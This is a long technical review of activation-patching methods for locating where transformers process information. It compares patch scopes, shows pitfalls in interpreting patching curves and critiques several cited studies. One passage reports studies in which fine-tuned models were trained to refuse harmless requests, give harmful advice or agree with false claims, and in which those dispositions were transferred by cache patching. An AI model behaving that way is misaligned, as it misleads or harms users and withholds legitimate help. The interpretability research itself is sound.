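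When a whole-position patch exchanges activations between two versions of a model, the endpoints differ from those of a patch within one model. At layer 0, both versions hold embeddings of the same prompt, which fine-tuning barely changes, so an exchange transfers almost none of the difference between them. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output layer come from the recipient, so an exchange transfers nearly all of it. Laubrock checked both ends, and in 15 of 16 cases the hybrid scored within 0.05 of the version it was expected to match. Between the ends, the curve shows how many of the donor's layers are needed to reproduce its behaviour.

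One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 238 summaries of German textbook chapters. Laubrock scores the answers by d′, which measures how well they distinguish human from AI summaries. It is 0 at chance and negative when the answers are worse than chance. Fine-tuning lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 8B and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 7B, both of which have 32 layers. In Apertus, putting eight base layers beneath 24 fine-tuned ones raised d′ to 0.59. In OLMo 2, putting six fine-tuned layers beneath 26 base ones lowered it to −0.48, almost the full decline. The early layers can therefore transfer the change to a network that otherwise lacks it, but Laubrock points out that this does not prove they compute it.

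Exchanging smaller sets of positions shows where in the prompt the change is at each depth. The prompt has an instruction, then the summary, then a question with a cue for the answer. The table covers exchanges from the fine-tuned version into the base version.

| Positions exchanged | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| All | Nearly the full change at layer 6 | About twice the full change at layer 8 |
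| Instruction before the summary | 34–48% at layers 6 to 10 | No consistent direction |
| The summary | None at any layer | 22–46% at layers 2 to 12, none from 14 |
| Question and cue after the summary | The full change from layer 12 | More than the full change, starting at layer 4 |

In OLMo 2, the same change appears at about layer 6 with an exchange at every position, but at about layer 12 with an exchange at only the question and cue. At layer 6, the instruction and the tokens after the summary each hold part of the change, and neither part is enough alone. By layer 12, the tokens after the summary hold all of it. The wide exchange therefore shows the layer by which the donor has produced the change, wherever it is in the prompt, and the narrow exchange shows the layer by which the change has reached the tokens near the answer.

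The depth found by an all-position exchange can also hide a difference between two models. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Fine-tuning helped here, raising d′ on 100 pairs of statements from 0.34 to 3.09 in OLMo 2 and from −0.86 to 3.64 in Apertus. All-position exchanges located this improvement mainly in layers 9 to 16 in both models, but narrower exchanges, again into the base versions, showed a difference between them. In OLMo 2, exchanging only the statement's own tokens at layer 12 transferred most of the improvement, which moved to the tokens after the statement in later layers.

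| Positions exchanged in OLMo 2 | Layer 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Tokens after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

In Apertus, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%, but the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whereas in Apertus it seems to have mainly changed how the model uses the statement to prepare an answer. Because the question came before the statement in these prompts, it might have affected how OLMo 2 processed the statement. Laubrock therefore repeated the test with the statement first, and the statement's tokens still transferred 75% at layer 12.

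The pattern differed again in two Gemma 3 models. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the repair at layer 16, while the tokens after it carried 9%. In Gemma 3 4B, inserting the fine-tuned model's statement states into the base model produced at most 19% of the repair, but inserting the base model's statement states into the fine-tuned model removed almost all of it at layers 11 and 14. These results need some caution because the Gemma base models rarely put much probability on either permitted answer. The 4B result still shows how a set of positions tested in only one direction can look much less important than it is.

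Some hybrids score outside the range of the two versions they combine. In Apertus, a single fine-tuned layer beneath 31 base layers gave a d′ of 0.73 on the textbook summaries, well above both versions. Of the 36 hybrids Laubrock built for this task, ten were reliably outside the range, six of them from Apertus. Laubrock stitched the same versions on a control task about general facts and found deviations of at most 0.08. But both versions did that task well, while their answers to the authorship question were close to chance, and a small disturbance can reorder the texts at that level. The control therefore can't rule out that mismatched layers produced some of the overshoot, so the general position of a change in the network is more trustworthy than the exact share transferred at one layer.

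A single token can also carry much of the difference between two versions of a model. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma-3-4B to resist misleading suggestions in multiple-choice questions. They copied one middle-layer state at the last token of the prompt from a trained version into the base model, which recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. They calculated this figure only on prompts where training had changed the model's answer from the suggested wrong one to the right one. The result fits Laubrock's finding that the change gathers at tokens near the answer by the middle of the network, but a last-token patch alone would not show which earlier tokens the change came from.

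### Answers longer than one token

The identity for whole-position patches guarantees only the first token of the answer. When a model generates text, it processes the prompt once and stores each token's keys and values at every layer in the KV cache, which it reads when processing each new token.

Suppose an experimenter patches every prompt position after layer l of an L-layer model and then lets the model continue.

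1. Blocks 1 to l have already computed their keys and values from corrupted states, and these stay in the cache.
2. Blocks l+1 to L compute theirs from clean states.
3. The last position of the prompt matches the clean run from layer l onwards, so the model produces the same probabilities for the first answer token as in the clean run.
4. When the model processes that first answer token to choose the next one, blocks 1 to l read the corrupted part of the cache and the later blocks read the clean part.

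A patch at layer 0 leaves the whole cache clean and reproduces the clean answer, if the model always picks its most likely token. A patch at layer L leaves the whole cache corrupted, so only the first token comes from the clean run. Between these layers, the curve depends on the layers at which the generated tokens get information from the prompt. The same applies to a score that sums the log-probabilities of several given answer tokens. If the patch also covers the answer tokens, and the answer text is the same in both runs, R is again 1 at every layer.

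Patching the cache at every layer removes the mismatch. Gao and Gao's induction for keys and values also covers generated tokens if those tokens are the same in both runs, so a complete cache patch within one model is as uninformative as a whole-position residual patch.

Whole-position patching becomes informative again when the source and target are different versions of a model. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) give the same prompt to a base model and to a version fine-tuned for a particular behaviour. They then replace one model's cache with the other's, and the receiving model generates the answer with its own weights. The patch would change nothing if the source and target were the same model. Loos and Eberle tested three models on 12 behaviours, with three patch scopes: every prompt token except the last, every prompt token, and every token including the generated ones.

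When given the fine-tuned models' cache, the base models generally adopted conventions such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. They did not gain the ability to extract structured records or turn sentences into formal parses, even when the cache covered every token. Patching all positions and layers thus separates behaviours that depend on how the model processed earlier tokens from behaviours that need the fine-tuned weights while the model writes. The result also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. With the base model's cache, one model fine-tuned at 10⁻⁵ stopped answering in German, but when it was fine-tuned at 2 × 10⁻⁴, 86% of its answers stayed in German.

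For trained dispositions, such as giving harmful advice or agreeing with false claims, adding the last prompt token to the patch made a substantial difference. In the Qwen models, a fine-tuned cache that lacked only this token did not make the base model misaligned. When the fine-tuned cache covered every token, including the generated ones, a base Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the version of the test based on bad medical advice, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the untouched base model. A patch that covers all but one token of a long prompt may therefore have a very different effect from a whole-position patch.

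The last prompt token belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes behaviour into such tokens because they are the same in every training example. Their token-by-token sweeps, which scored from 0 to 1 how close patching moved the base model's output to the fine-tuned model's, support this. In Qwen3.5-4B, patching everything up to the end of the user's message scored only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions, and the nine template tokens that followed produced nearly all of the remaining shift. In Qwen2.5-7B, system prompt tokens at the start contributed much of the shift for several behaviours.

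The effect of a residual-stream patch between two versions of a model depends on both their different weights and the mixed cache that the patch creates. A patch at an early layer transfers little of the donor's processing, because the recipient's layers do the rest. A patch at a late layer transfers more, but leaves most of the cache as the recipient computed it. Loos and Eberle describe an experiment in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026, *BLOCK-EM*) patched base-model states at the prompt positions into a misaligned fine-tuned model. Misalignment fell most when they patched earlier layers. For answers of several sentences, this could mean that having most of the cache computed from base-model states matters more than extra layers of donor processing. It doesn't necessarily mean that early layers produce the misalignment.

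### A "top layer" with an unstated scope

These distinctions affect how to read *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026), which concludes that language models process bad news in early layers and good news in later ones. The study covers three models with 16 to 36 layers. For each of 100 situations, it compares a neutral prompt, such as one about receiving an email from a PhD programme, with a version in which the programme accepts the writer and one in which it rejects them. The score is the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted". Venkatesh patches clean states into the neutral run at each layer and calls the layer where this changes the score most the "top layer". This layer lies at 53% to 66% of the network's depth for good news and at 14% to 27% for bad news.

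The study's method description specifies the layer of each patch but not the token positions. If the patches covered every position, the effect at every layer would equal the full gap between the clean and neutral scores. Which layer appeared to have the largest effect would then depend only on rounding errors, which are fairly large in the study's 16-bit arithmetic.

The study's figures make it unlikely that the patches covered whole positions. If they had, the largest effect for each prompt would equal its score gap, so the two should correlate almost perfectly across prompts. For good news, the rank correlations are only 0.14, 0.37 and 0.11. Differences in padding between the prompts could make them differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain correlations this low.

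The patches may have covered only the last token, where the study later adds steering vectors. If so, the meaning of "maximum" is critical. Good news raises the score and bad news lowers it, so a successful patch from a bad-news prompt has a negative effect. Suppose a six-layer model processes both kinds of news identically.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of good-news patch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
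| Effect of bad-news patch | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −4 |

The largest absolute effect is at layer 4 in both rows. The largest signed effect is also at layer 4 for good news, but for bad news it is at layer 0 or 1, where the patch does nothing. A program that takes the signed maximum would report early processing of bad news and late processing of good news in a model that treats them identically. Venkatesh defines the effect as the change in score and does not mention taking absolute values before choosing the top layer. Dividing each effect by the score gap, as R does, would prevent this error by making the effects of successful patches positive in both conditions.

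The study also includes heatmaps of single-token patches, and in the bad-news examples the activity is concentrated in the first few layers. If the top layers came from patches like these, an early peak would be more than an effect of the sign. It would still be hard to interpret, because the prompts match in length but not word by word. If every word is one token, "rejected" in the PhD example lines up with "an" in the neutral prompt, so patching it at layer 0 gives "I just received rejected email about my PhD program today". An early effect would then mostly show that having "rejected" in the prompt changes the model's response.

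Steering provides a partial check. Venkatesh took a direction from the last token's states at each condition's top layer and added it to neutral prompts. The good-news direction shifted the score steadily in all three models. The bad-news direction had a strong effect in the Llama model but a weak and fairly flat one in both Qwen models, as expected if the last token did not yet hold the news at that layer. The models' unpatched outputs do differ between good and bad news, regardless of patch scope, but the claim that the models process bad news earlier depends on which tokens the patches covered and how the analysis treated negative effects.

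## Changed-region patches and how their effect fades with depth

The architecture guarantees that recovery from a changed-region patch starts at 1 and, if the region excludes the last token, ends at 0 as patching depth increases. An experiment can show the depth at which recovery falls and which tokens take over the effect.

### Finding the region

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* applies the method to five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It corrupts prompts either by replacing words with function words such as "the" or by shuffling the letters within words.

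1. Split both prompts into tokens, and discard the pair if the token counts differ.
2. Compare the prompts token by token, and mark every position where the tokens differ.
3. Patch all the marked positions together at one layer, and repeat for other layers.

Words can be misaligned even when the token counts are equal, so the marked positions are worth checking by eye. To save computation, the paper patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one, so it can locate a change in the curve only to within about five layers.

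A changed-region patch covers the same token positions at every layer, but the difference between the runs spreads to other positions. The difference enters the network in the changed region, and after the first block the states of later tokens usually differ too, because those tokens have attended to the region. With depth, the changed region makes up a smaller and smaller share of the positions that differ.

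### Why recovery falls

A patch after layer l can change only what later blocks compute. Any token that attended to the region in blocks 1 to l has already taken in corrupted information, and restoring the region afterwards does not remove it. Recovery at layer l therefore reflects how much of the region's influence has yet to leave it. In the toy model with two routes, recovery at A drops by 0.6 at block 2 and by 0.4 at block 5, exactly the shares of the value that leave A at those blocks. In a real model the drops are a rougher guide. For example, if attention copies the same information to another token at two layers and one clean copy is enough, recovery does not drop after the first copy.

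If patching a changed token still works at some depth, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, take this to mean that either its information has not yet spread or it will pass directly from that token to the last one. Their prompts are short family stories that end with an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They changed one relationship word in each story, so the changed region was a single token, and kept only the stories where this changed the model's top answer.

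In most of the pretrained models that Curth and colleagues patched, recovery at the changed word fell at earlier layers when the story contained more relationships. This is probably because information from the word reaches other tokens at earlier layers in longer stories. Curth and colleagues conclude that the models use more layers to combine information across tokens in these stories. It would probably be wrong to treat the fall as the depth at which the model "processes" the word and conclude that it processes harder stories faster.

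Even with the same model and pair of prompts, the depth at which a patch's effect falls can also depend on which prompt the experimenter calls clean. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task and found that restoring "brother" in a run that contained "uncle" worked much less well than restoring "uncle" in a run that contained "brother". The trained models attended more to words like "uncle", probably because an extra sibling in the chain seldom changes the answer. If the corrupted prompt contains "uncle", that information has already spread to many tokens by the time of the patch, whereas information from "brother" has spread little, so a restored "uncle" can still have its usual effect.

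The effect of a changed-region patch can fall with depth even when the region still holds the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example from a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. This kind of model divides an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and computes its answer from an additional classification token. The clean image contains two objects, and the corrupted image lacks one of them. Copying clean states to the location of the missing object changes the count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers.

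Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the total count from a single token's state. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the answer because no later layer passed the information on. Zero recovery can therefore occur even when a token's state contains relevant information. The probes covered object tokens in general, so they do not establish that the changed token kept its original content.

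In the middle layers, the effect also moved to the token of an object that looked the same in both images, and copying that token's state changed the count from 1 to 2. In the last layers, only copying the classification token's state had this effect. A changed-region sweep would have detected the effect in the early layers but missed it in the middle and last layers.

### Averages over groups of different sizes

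An experimenter can follow the effect out of the changed region by patching the remaining tokens as a second group. The 20-fold difference between corrupted and clean positions described earlier, and its reversal by layers 3 to 4, come from a 10-layer model without MLP blocks, trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The corrupted prompt replaces some of the numbers, for example with 0, but the correct next number stays the same. Layer 0 in this paper is the output of the first block, so clean positions can already have some effect there. At the embeddings, they would have none.

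These figures are averages per position, so they can give a misleading impression of each group's total effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* corrupts between 10% and 90% of the numbers in a sequence. Suppose a prompt has 100 patchable positions, and each corrupted position has 20 times the effect of a clean one.

| Corrupted positions | Clean positions | Total effect of corrupted group, relative to clean group |
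|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.2 times |
| 50 | 50 | 20 times |
| 90 | 10 | 180 times |

The reversal also depends on group size. If 10 corrupted and 90 clean positions have the same total effect, the corrupted ones have nine times the effect per position, and the ratio flips if the group sizes are swapped. The averages can therefore cross several layers later or earlier than the totals in the same model.

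An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed within a group. When the researchers patched positions one at a time, a small subset accounted for most of the effect. The paper also averages absolute changes in the correct token's logit, so a patch that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that restores it. The model often answers correctly despite the corruption, which leaves a small gap between the runs and would make R unstable. This may be why the researchers didn't use R, but without it, the curves cannot show what share of the gap either group restores.

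The pretrained models show the same reversal on science questions, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, though its depth varies with the task. The reversal itself seems reliable, but the exact crossover layer is less so, given the averaging and the five-layer steps.

### A carrier outside the changed region

In Laya, the model that scores options at marker tokens, an experimenter who patches only the obvious positions can miss a lot. The changed region is the options' names, which the corrupted prompt pairs with the wrong descriptions. The earlier table gave recovery on 160 questions. The curves were similar on another 160 questions, of types that Khan and colleagues had not used to choose which components to study.

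| Patched tokens | Layer 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names, markers and descriptions | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On both sets, patching the markers recovers less than 0.05 up to layer 12 and at least 0.70 by layer 16. Patching the descriptions, the question or the text to be judged recovers almost nothing at any layer, so the effect evidently passes from the names to the markers.

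The markers are the same token in both prompts, so a changed-region patch leaves them out. They also come before the text the model has to judge, so none of them is the last token of the input. An experimenter who patched only the names and the last token would see the effect disappear around layers 16 to 20 and would probably not find where it had moved. The nearly flat curve for all three groups together would not show the move either.

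Patching a marker early fails because the marker attends to the corrupted name again in later layers. Khan and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name and counting how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. Blocking this attention in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate from 67% to 16% and left accuracy on the original prompts at 90%. In the same layers, blocking attention from the markers to the question or to the other options made little difference.

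Blocking layer 16 had the largest effect of any single layer, lowering the rate by 41 percentage points. On the first set of questions, recovery from patching the names also drops most steeply at layer 16, from 0.90 to 0.56. This supports the interpretation that the changed-region curve drops where other tokens take in the information.

Probes on the markers identified the option's name with at least 90% accuracy from the first layer, long before patching the markers had any effect. Probing would therefore have suggested a much earlier depth than patching did. Information that reached the markers in the middle layers determined the answer.

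Laya's markers differ from the relay token in the toy model because Laya computes its scores at the markers. They are therefore the destination of the information, much as the last token is in an ordinary language model. This means the destination is not always the last position.

Curth and colleagues found something closer to a relay through intermediate tokens in their family stories. In models with all weights trained on the task, patching either the changed word or the last token recovered little across a wide band of layers. Single-token patches showed that relationship words later in the story carried part of the information. These models apparently learned to combine relationships as they read the story, before reaching the question at the end. When only the attention weights were trained, later relationship words carried less of the effect.

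### Regions of a chart

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* applies changed-region patches to images and tests a relay directly. It gives synthetic bar charts to two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 language layers) and InternVL3.5-8B (36), and asks for the exact value of one bar. The corrupted chart differs from the original in a single feature, such as the bar's height, the axis scale or the colours the legend assigns to each series. Each comparison uses 500 chart pairs on which both models answer both versions correctly, so the results don't cover charts the models misread.

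The researchers define the changed region of a picture in pixels and patch every image token that overlaps it. When the bar's height changes by one axis tick, they compare the strip at the top, which differs, with the body of the bar, which stays the same. The table gives the recovery from patching each region just before the first language layer.

| Patched region | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
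| Changed top of the bar | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Unchanged body of the bar | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The top recovers far more than the body, although it covers fewer than half as many tokens on average. The difference is almost the same when only pairs where the top covers no more tokens than the body are included.

The recovery from the body is more surprising, because patching unchanged tokens at the embeddings has no effect in a text prompt. Here the image tokens have already passed through a vision encoder, which mixes information from different parts of the picture, so a token's state can change even if its pixels do not. Some tokens on the boundary may also overlap both regions and count towards each. A changed-region curve, which always starts at 1 for text, may therefore not start at 1 when the regions are drawn on an image. In Qwen, extending each region to the surrounding tokens raised the recovery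 from the changed top to 0.91.

Since the curves start at different heights, a fixed threshold would partly measure how well each region captured the change. The paper therefore also reports the depth at which each curve falls to half its starting value. In Qwen, this happens at about layers 16 to 17 for the bar regions and at layer 22 for the axis scale. In InternVL, the two depths are only about one layer apart and in the opposite order. The paper does not claim that the model first measures the bar and then applies the scale.

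In both models, the recovery from patching the legend declines at earlier layers than the recovery from patching the bar or the axis. As the legend's effect declines in the middle layers, patching the question tokens that name the series begins to restore the answer, even though the question is the same in both runs. The last token becomes important in later layers. This order suggests that information passes from one group of tokens to the next, but separate curves for each group cannot prove it.

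To test the connection, the researchers made two changes in the same run. They first copied clean states into the legend at an early layer, which restored most of the answer preference. They then reset one group of tokens to its corrupted states at a later layer. If the legend's influence passes through those tokens at that layer, resetting them should undo part of the recovery. They chose the layers on 100 questions and measured the effect on 400 questions about different charts.

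| Tokens reset after the legend patch | R in InternVL3.5 | R in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Series name in the question | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Category name in the question | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| The bar in question | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Resetting the series name removes about 23% of the recovery in InternVL and 44% in Qwen. In the toy model, patching A after layer 1 and then resetting B after layer 3 would remove all of it. In the real models, other tokens may carry the rest. Some of the information may also have already left the series name, or not yet reached it, at the one layer where the researchers reset it. The test therefore shows that the series name relays some of the information, but not how much of the total.

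The study also changes the category name, the series name, or both in the question. Recovery at the changed tokens persists into later layers for the category name than for the series name, and changing both gives a curve in between. The paper describes the combined curve as non-additive, but one would expect a roughly intermediate curve if the effects were additive. R divides by the gap for each pair of prompts, so the combined R would be a weighted average of the two separate values, not their sum.

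A final experiment combines regions from different charts. One source chart changes only the height of the bar, another changes only the axis scale, and the researchers copy the changed region from each into a third run. The correct answer for the combination differs from the answer to either source chart. Among four candidate answers, InternVL preferred the correct one in 99.6% of cases and Qwen in 90.8%. When both regions came from a single chart with both changes, Qwen also reached 99.6%. The models can therefore answer correctly from regions taken from separate runs, though Qwen's results suggest that image regions also carry some information about the chart they came from.

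### Matching regions across examples

Patching position by position requires the two prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, but different pairs can have different lengths. Averaging results across pairs by position number would mix unrelated words, since position 5 might be a name in one pair and a verb in another. Curth and colleagues avoided this by grouping results according to which relationship in the story they had changed, wherever it appeared.

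*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea with a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In a set of prompts about how long events lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject, even though they contain different numbers of tokens.

They use schemas to find circuits made of edges, which are connections between model components such as attention heads and MLP blocks.

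1. For each example, estimate how much patching each edge would change the output, separately at each token position. The estimate uses gradients, because running a separate patch for every edge would take too long.
2. Add up the estimates for edges that connect the same components and the same spans.
3. Average these sums over all the examples, as if each span were a single position.
4. Build a circuit from the edges with the strongest effects, then translate its spans back into token positions for each example.

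The schema aligns examples with one another, but it does not align a clean prompt with a corrupted prompt of a different length, because the first step still compares states position by position.

Many automatic methods skip the alignment and combine an edge's scores over all positions. This can hide an important edge, because a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another add up to 0, which ranks the edge below one that scores 3 at a single position. It can also rank an edge with a small effect at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

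Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like Nanda's example about John and Mary. Preventing effects of opposite sign from cancelling replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Separately, ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total over positions, replaced 17.5%. Changing the data sample replaced only about 4%, so random variation does not explain these differences.

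On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year, position-aware circuits matched the full model's behaviour about as well as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference arises because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every token even if the model needs it at only one. Ignoring position also loses information about where in the prompt each component matters.

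Spans can also be coarse or fine. For the year prompts, a schema written by a language model put all four digits of the starting year into one span. A schema written by people and an automatic schema based on which tokens most affected the model's output both separated the first two digits from the last two, which determine whether the answer is late enough. The schema with one span for the year gave less faithful circuits at small sizes, though it did better as the circuits grew.

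Adding scores within a span can also bring back some of the cancellation the method is meant to avoid. Shorter spans reduce this risk but are harder to match across varied text. Every example must contain the same spans in the same order, so a dataset that names the place before the person in some examples and after in others needs a separate schema and circuit for each order.

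## Single-token patches and why they place behaviour late

Experimenters who patch one token usually choose the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from the state there. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations, gives two more reasons. Attention has already brought information from the whole prompt to the last position. The last token also has a clear counterpart in the other run, while most positions may not, because a prompt with such hints may be longer than a neutral one.

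Attention needs several layers to bring the information to the last token. Patching the last token after layer l leaves corrupted states at all the other positions, and every later attention block can still read them. The patch works only if the clean information has already reached the last token and corrupted information from later layers does not outweigh it. Suppose attention copies a name to the last token at layer 12 and again at layer 20, and the second copy outweighs the first. The clean name would be present from layer 12, but a last-token patch would recover little before layer 20. The onset of a last-token curve therefore marks the last transfer that the answer depends on, which can come many layers after the first. In the 36-layer model studied in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, for example, last-token recovery is still below 10% at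 layer 20.

Last-token recovery must reach 1 by the final layer, so a search for the layers with the largest effect tends to select late ones. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* patches the last token's state after each attention block, scores how close the output comes to that of the prompt with the hints, and keeps the ten highest-scoring layers. No information moves between tokens after the last attention block, so patching the whole residual stream there must reproduce the hinted prompt's output, whatever the hint. The selected layers' high scores therefore do not show that the model personalises its answers there. The layers may still be useful, because the size of the difference between the runs with and without the hints at these layers correlates with the shift in recommendations, by up to 0.87.

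### One fact, two tokens

Agarwal's *Relation Before Entity* has the clearest comparison of a last-token curve with another curve for the same behaviour. Its paired prompts ask for the same relation but name different entities, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". At every second layer, Agarwal copied one state from the Japan prompt into the France prompt, either at the country's token or at "is". A patch succeeded if the model then answered "Tokyo". The experiment covers 83 records from eight families of prompts: capitals, languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols.

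In the early and middle layers, patching the entity token succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, while patching the last token succeeded about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, patching the last token succeeded 88% to 97% of the time, and patching the entity token 2% to 4%. The table gives the crossover layer for each model.

| Model | Number of layers | Crossover layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
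| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 18–20 | 64–71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 20–22 | 63–69% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 24–26 | 75–81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 | 89% |

The entity-token curve shows information leaving the country's token, and the last-token curve shows it arriving at "is". Both curves are correct, but either can mislead on its own. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last-token curve suggests that the model doesn't use the country until the last few layers, while the entity-token curve suggests that the country matters from the start and is no longer used by layer 32. In Llama-3-8B, the two curves lead to opposite conclusions about whether the first 20 layers matter at all.

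Agarwal concludes that the late onset reflects "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The evidence for routing is good, although the architecture guarantees part of the pattern. When the entity is a single token, that token is the entire changed region, so patching it at the embeddings is the same as replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt. Success in the earliest layers therefore shows only that the prompt names a country. However, success stays high across so many layers because of how the model processes the prompt. Until success falls, the last token has taken in little that attention to the country token in later layers could not correct.

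The near-perfect mirror image has a similar explanation. In all eight families, the entity comes directly before the final "is", and everything before the entity is the same in both prompts. With a single-token entity, the runs can differ only at the entity and the final "is", with no token between them to act as a relay. A longer prompt could have a band of layers in which both patches fail, as in the relay example and in some of the family stories that Curth and colleagues studied.

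The patches don't justify the word "knowledge", because the entity-token curve would be the same whether the state at "Japan" contained the capital or only the country.

The 2.4% floor equals two of the 83 records. A last-token patch in the first layers changes almost nothing, so in these two pairs the unpatched output probably already counted as the other prompt's answer. Success rates based on answer switching can have a small floor like this, which a recovery score would subtract.

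### The last token against all the others

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) patched either the last token or every token except the last, so that no relay token could be missed. Yan gave Llama-3-8B sums in the form "Calculate: 347+285 =" with a space at the end. The model's tokenizer has one token for each whole number up to 1,000, so the answer is one token. Yan used only pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly the sum from the source prompt.

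| Patched tokens | Layers 0–16 | Layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All other tokens | About 0.99 | About 0.00 |

Together, the two patches make up a whole-position patch, with each position in exactly one of two groups. Any information that affects the answer must therefore be in one group, in the other or divided between them. If information about the numbers had passed through the equals sign on its way to the last token, the larger group would still have included it.

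The complement identity also links the two curves, because copying the last token's state from prompt A into prompt B creates the same hybrid as copying all the other states from B into A. The first patch succeeds if the model gives A's sum, and the second if it gives B's sum. If every pair is run in both directions, the two success rates add up to at most 1, and the shortfall is the share of hybrids that produce neither sum. The reversal in the table is therefore one finding, not two that confirm each other. The second curve does show that the shortfall is tiny, so the model almost never mixes the two problems, for instance by adding one number from each.

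Yan also checked the boundary by setting the output of every attention block from a given layer onwards to zero. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or more when this began at layer 18 but fell to about zero when it began at layer 17. Layer 17 therefore seems to be the last layer where attention is essential, which agrees with the patching table. However, Yan describes the boundary as layer 16 in some places and layer 17 in others, and says that attention is dispensable from layer 17, so the exact number is uncertain by one. Agarwal's crossover for facts and word forms comes three to five layers later in the same model, so the depth at which the last token takes over is evidently not fixed for a given network.

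Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found almost the same layers in Llama-3-8B without copying states between two prompts. They replaced each token's state after the first layers with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same place. This kept the information that the token was, say, a 42 in a sum, but removed information about the other numbers. On sums of three numbers, the model still worked when this lasted for 15 layers and failed when it lasted for 16. They then let only the last token take in information from the others, and only in the next two layers. The reduced model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. These two layers, numbered 15 and 16 counting from zero, fit Yan's boundary.

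Mamidanna and colleagues also converted the last token's state after each layer into scores for the vocabulary, as if the network ended there. The correct sum did not appear reliably among the top three tokens until about layer 24. Between layers 17 and 24, the last token seems to hold the numbers to be added, or a partly finished calculation, but not yet a readable sum. A successful patch at this boundary therefore probably transfers those numbers or that partial calculation, and the boundary looks more like the point where the inputs have arrived than the point of "result-writing", as Yan calls it. The conversion can miss an answer in a form that the output layer cannot yet use, so the sum may be complete somewhat before layer 24.

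The last-token onset is therefore late compared with the appearance of the numbers in the prompt, but early compared with the addition. This finding also applies to a narrow task. When Mamidanna and colleagues put the same two-number sums into word problems or Python code, the full model still answered almost perfectly, while the reduced model got at most 2% right.

### Different information arrives at different layers

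A last-token curve also depends on which difference between the prompts the experimenter is tracking. In Agarwal's results, for example, the onset is earlier for relations than for entities. Another experiment, in which the prompts differed in both relation and entity, shows why the output measure matters. The source prompt asked for the official language of Japan, and the prompt receiving the patch asked for the capital of France. Patches in the middle layers mostly produced "French", which combines the source's relation with the receiver's country, while late patches produced "Japanese".

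The late answers overtook the mixed ones at layer 18 in both Llama models, layer 24 in Phi-2 and layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B. Each of these is within two layers of the model's crossover between the entity token and the last token. An experimenter who checked only for the source's answer, "Japanese", would have recorded failures throughout the middle layers, even though many of those patches changed the output systematically.

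Agarwal adds a last stage in which patches from unrelated prompts also overwrite the answer, with success rates that peak between 92% and 97%. The architecture guarantees overwriting at the final layer, so an untrained model would also have this stage. How many layers before the end the overwriting begins depends on the model.

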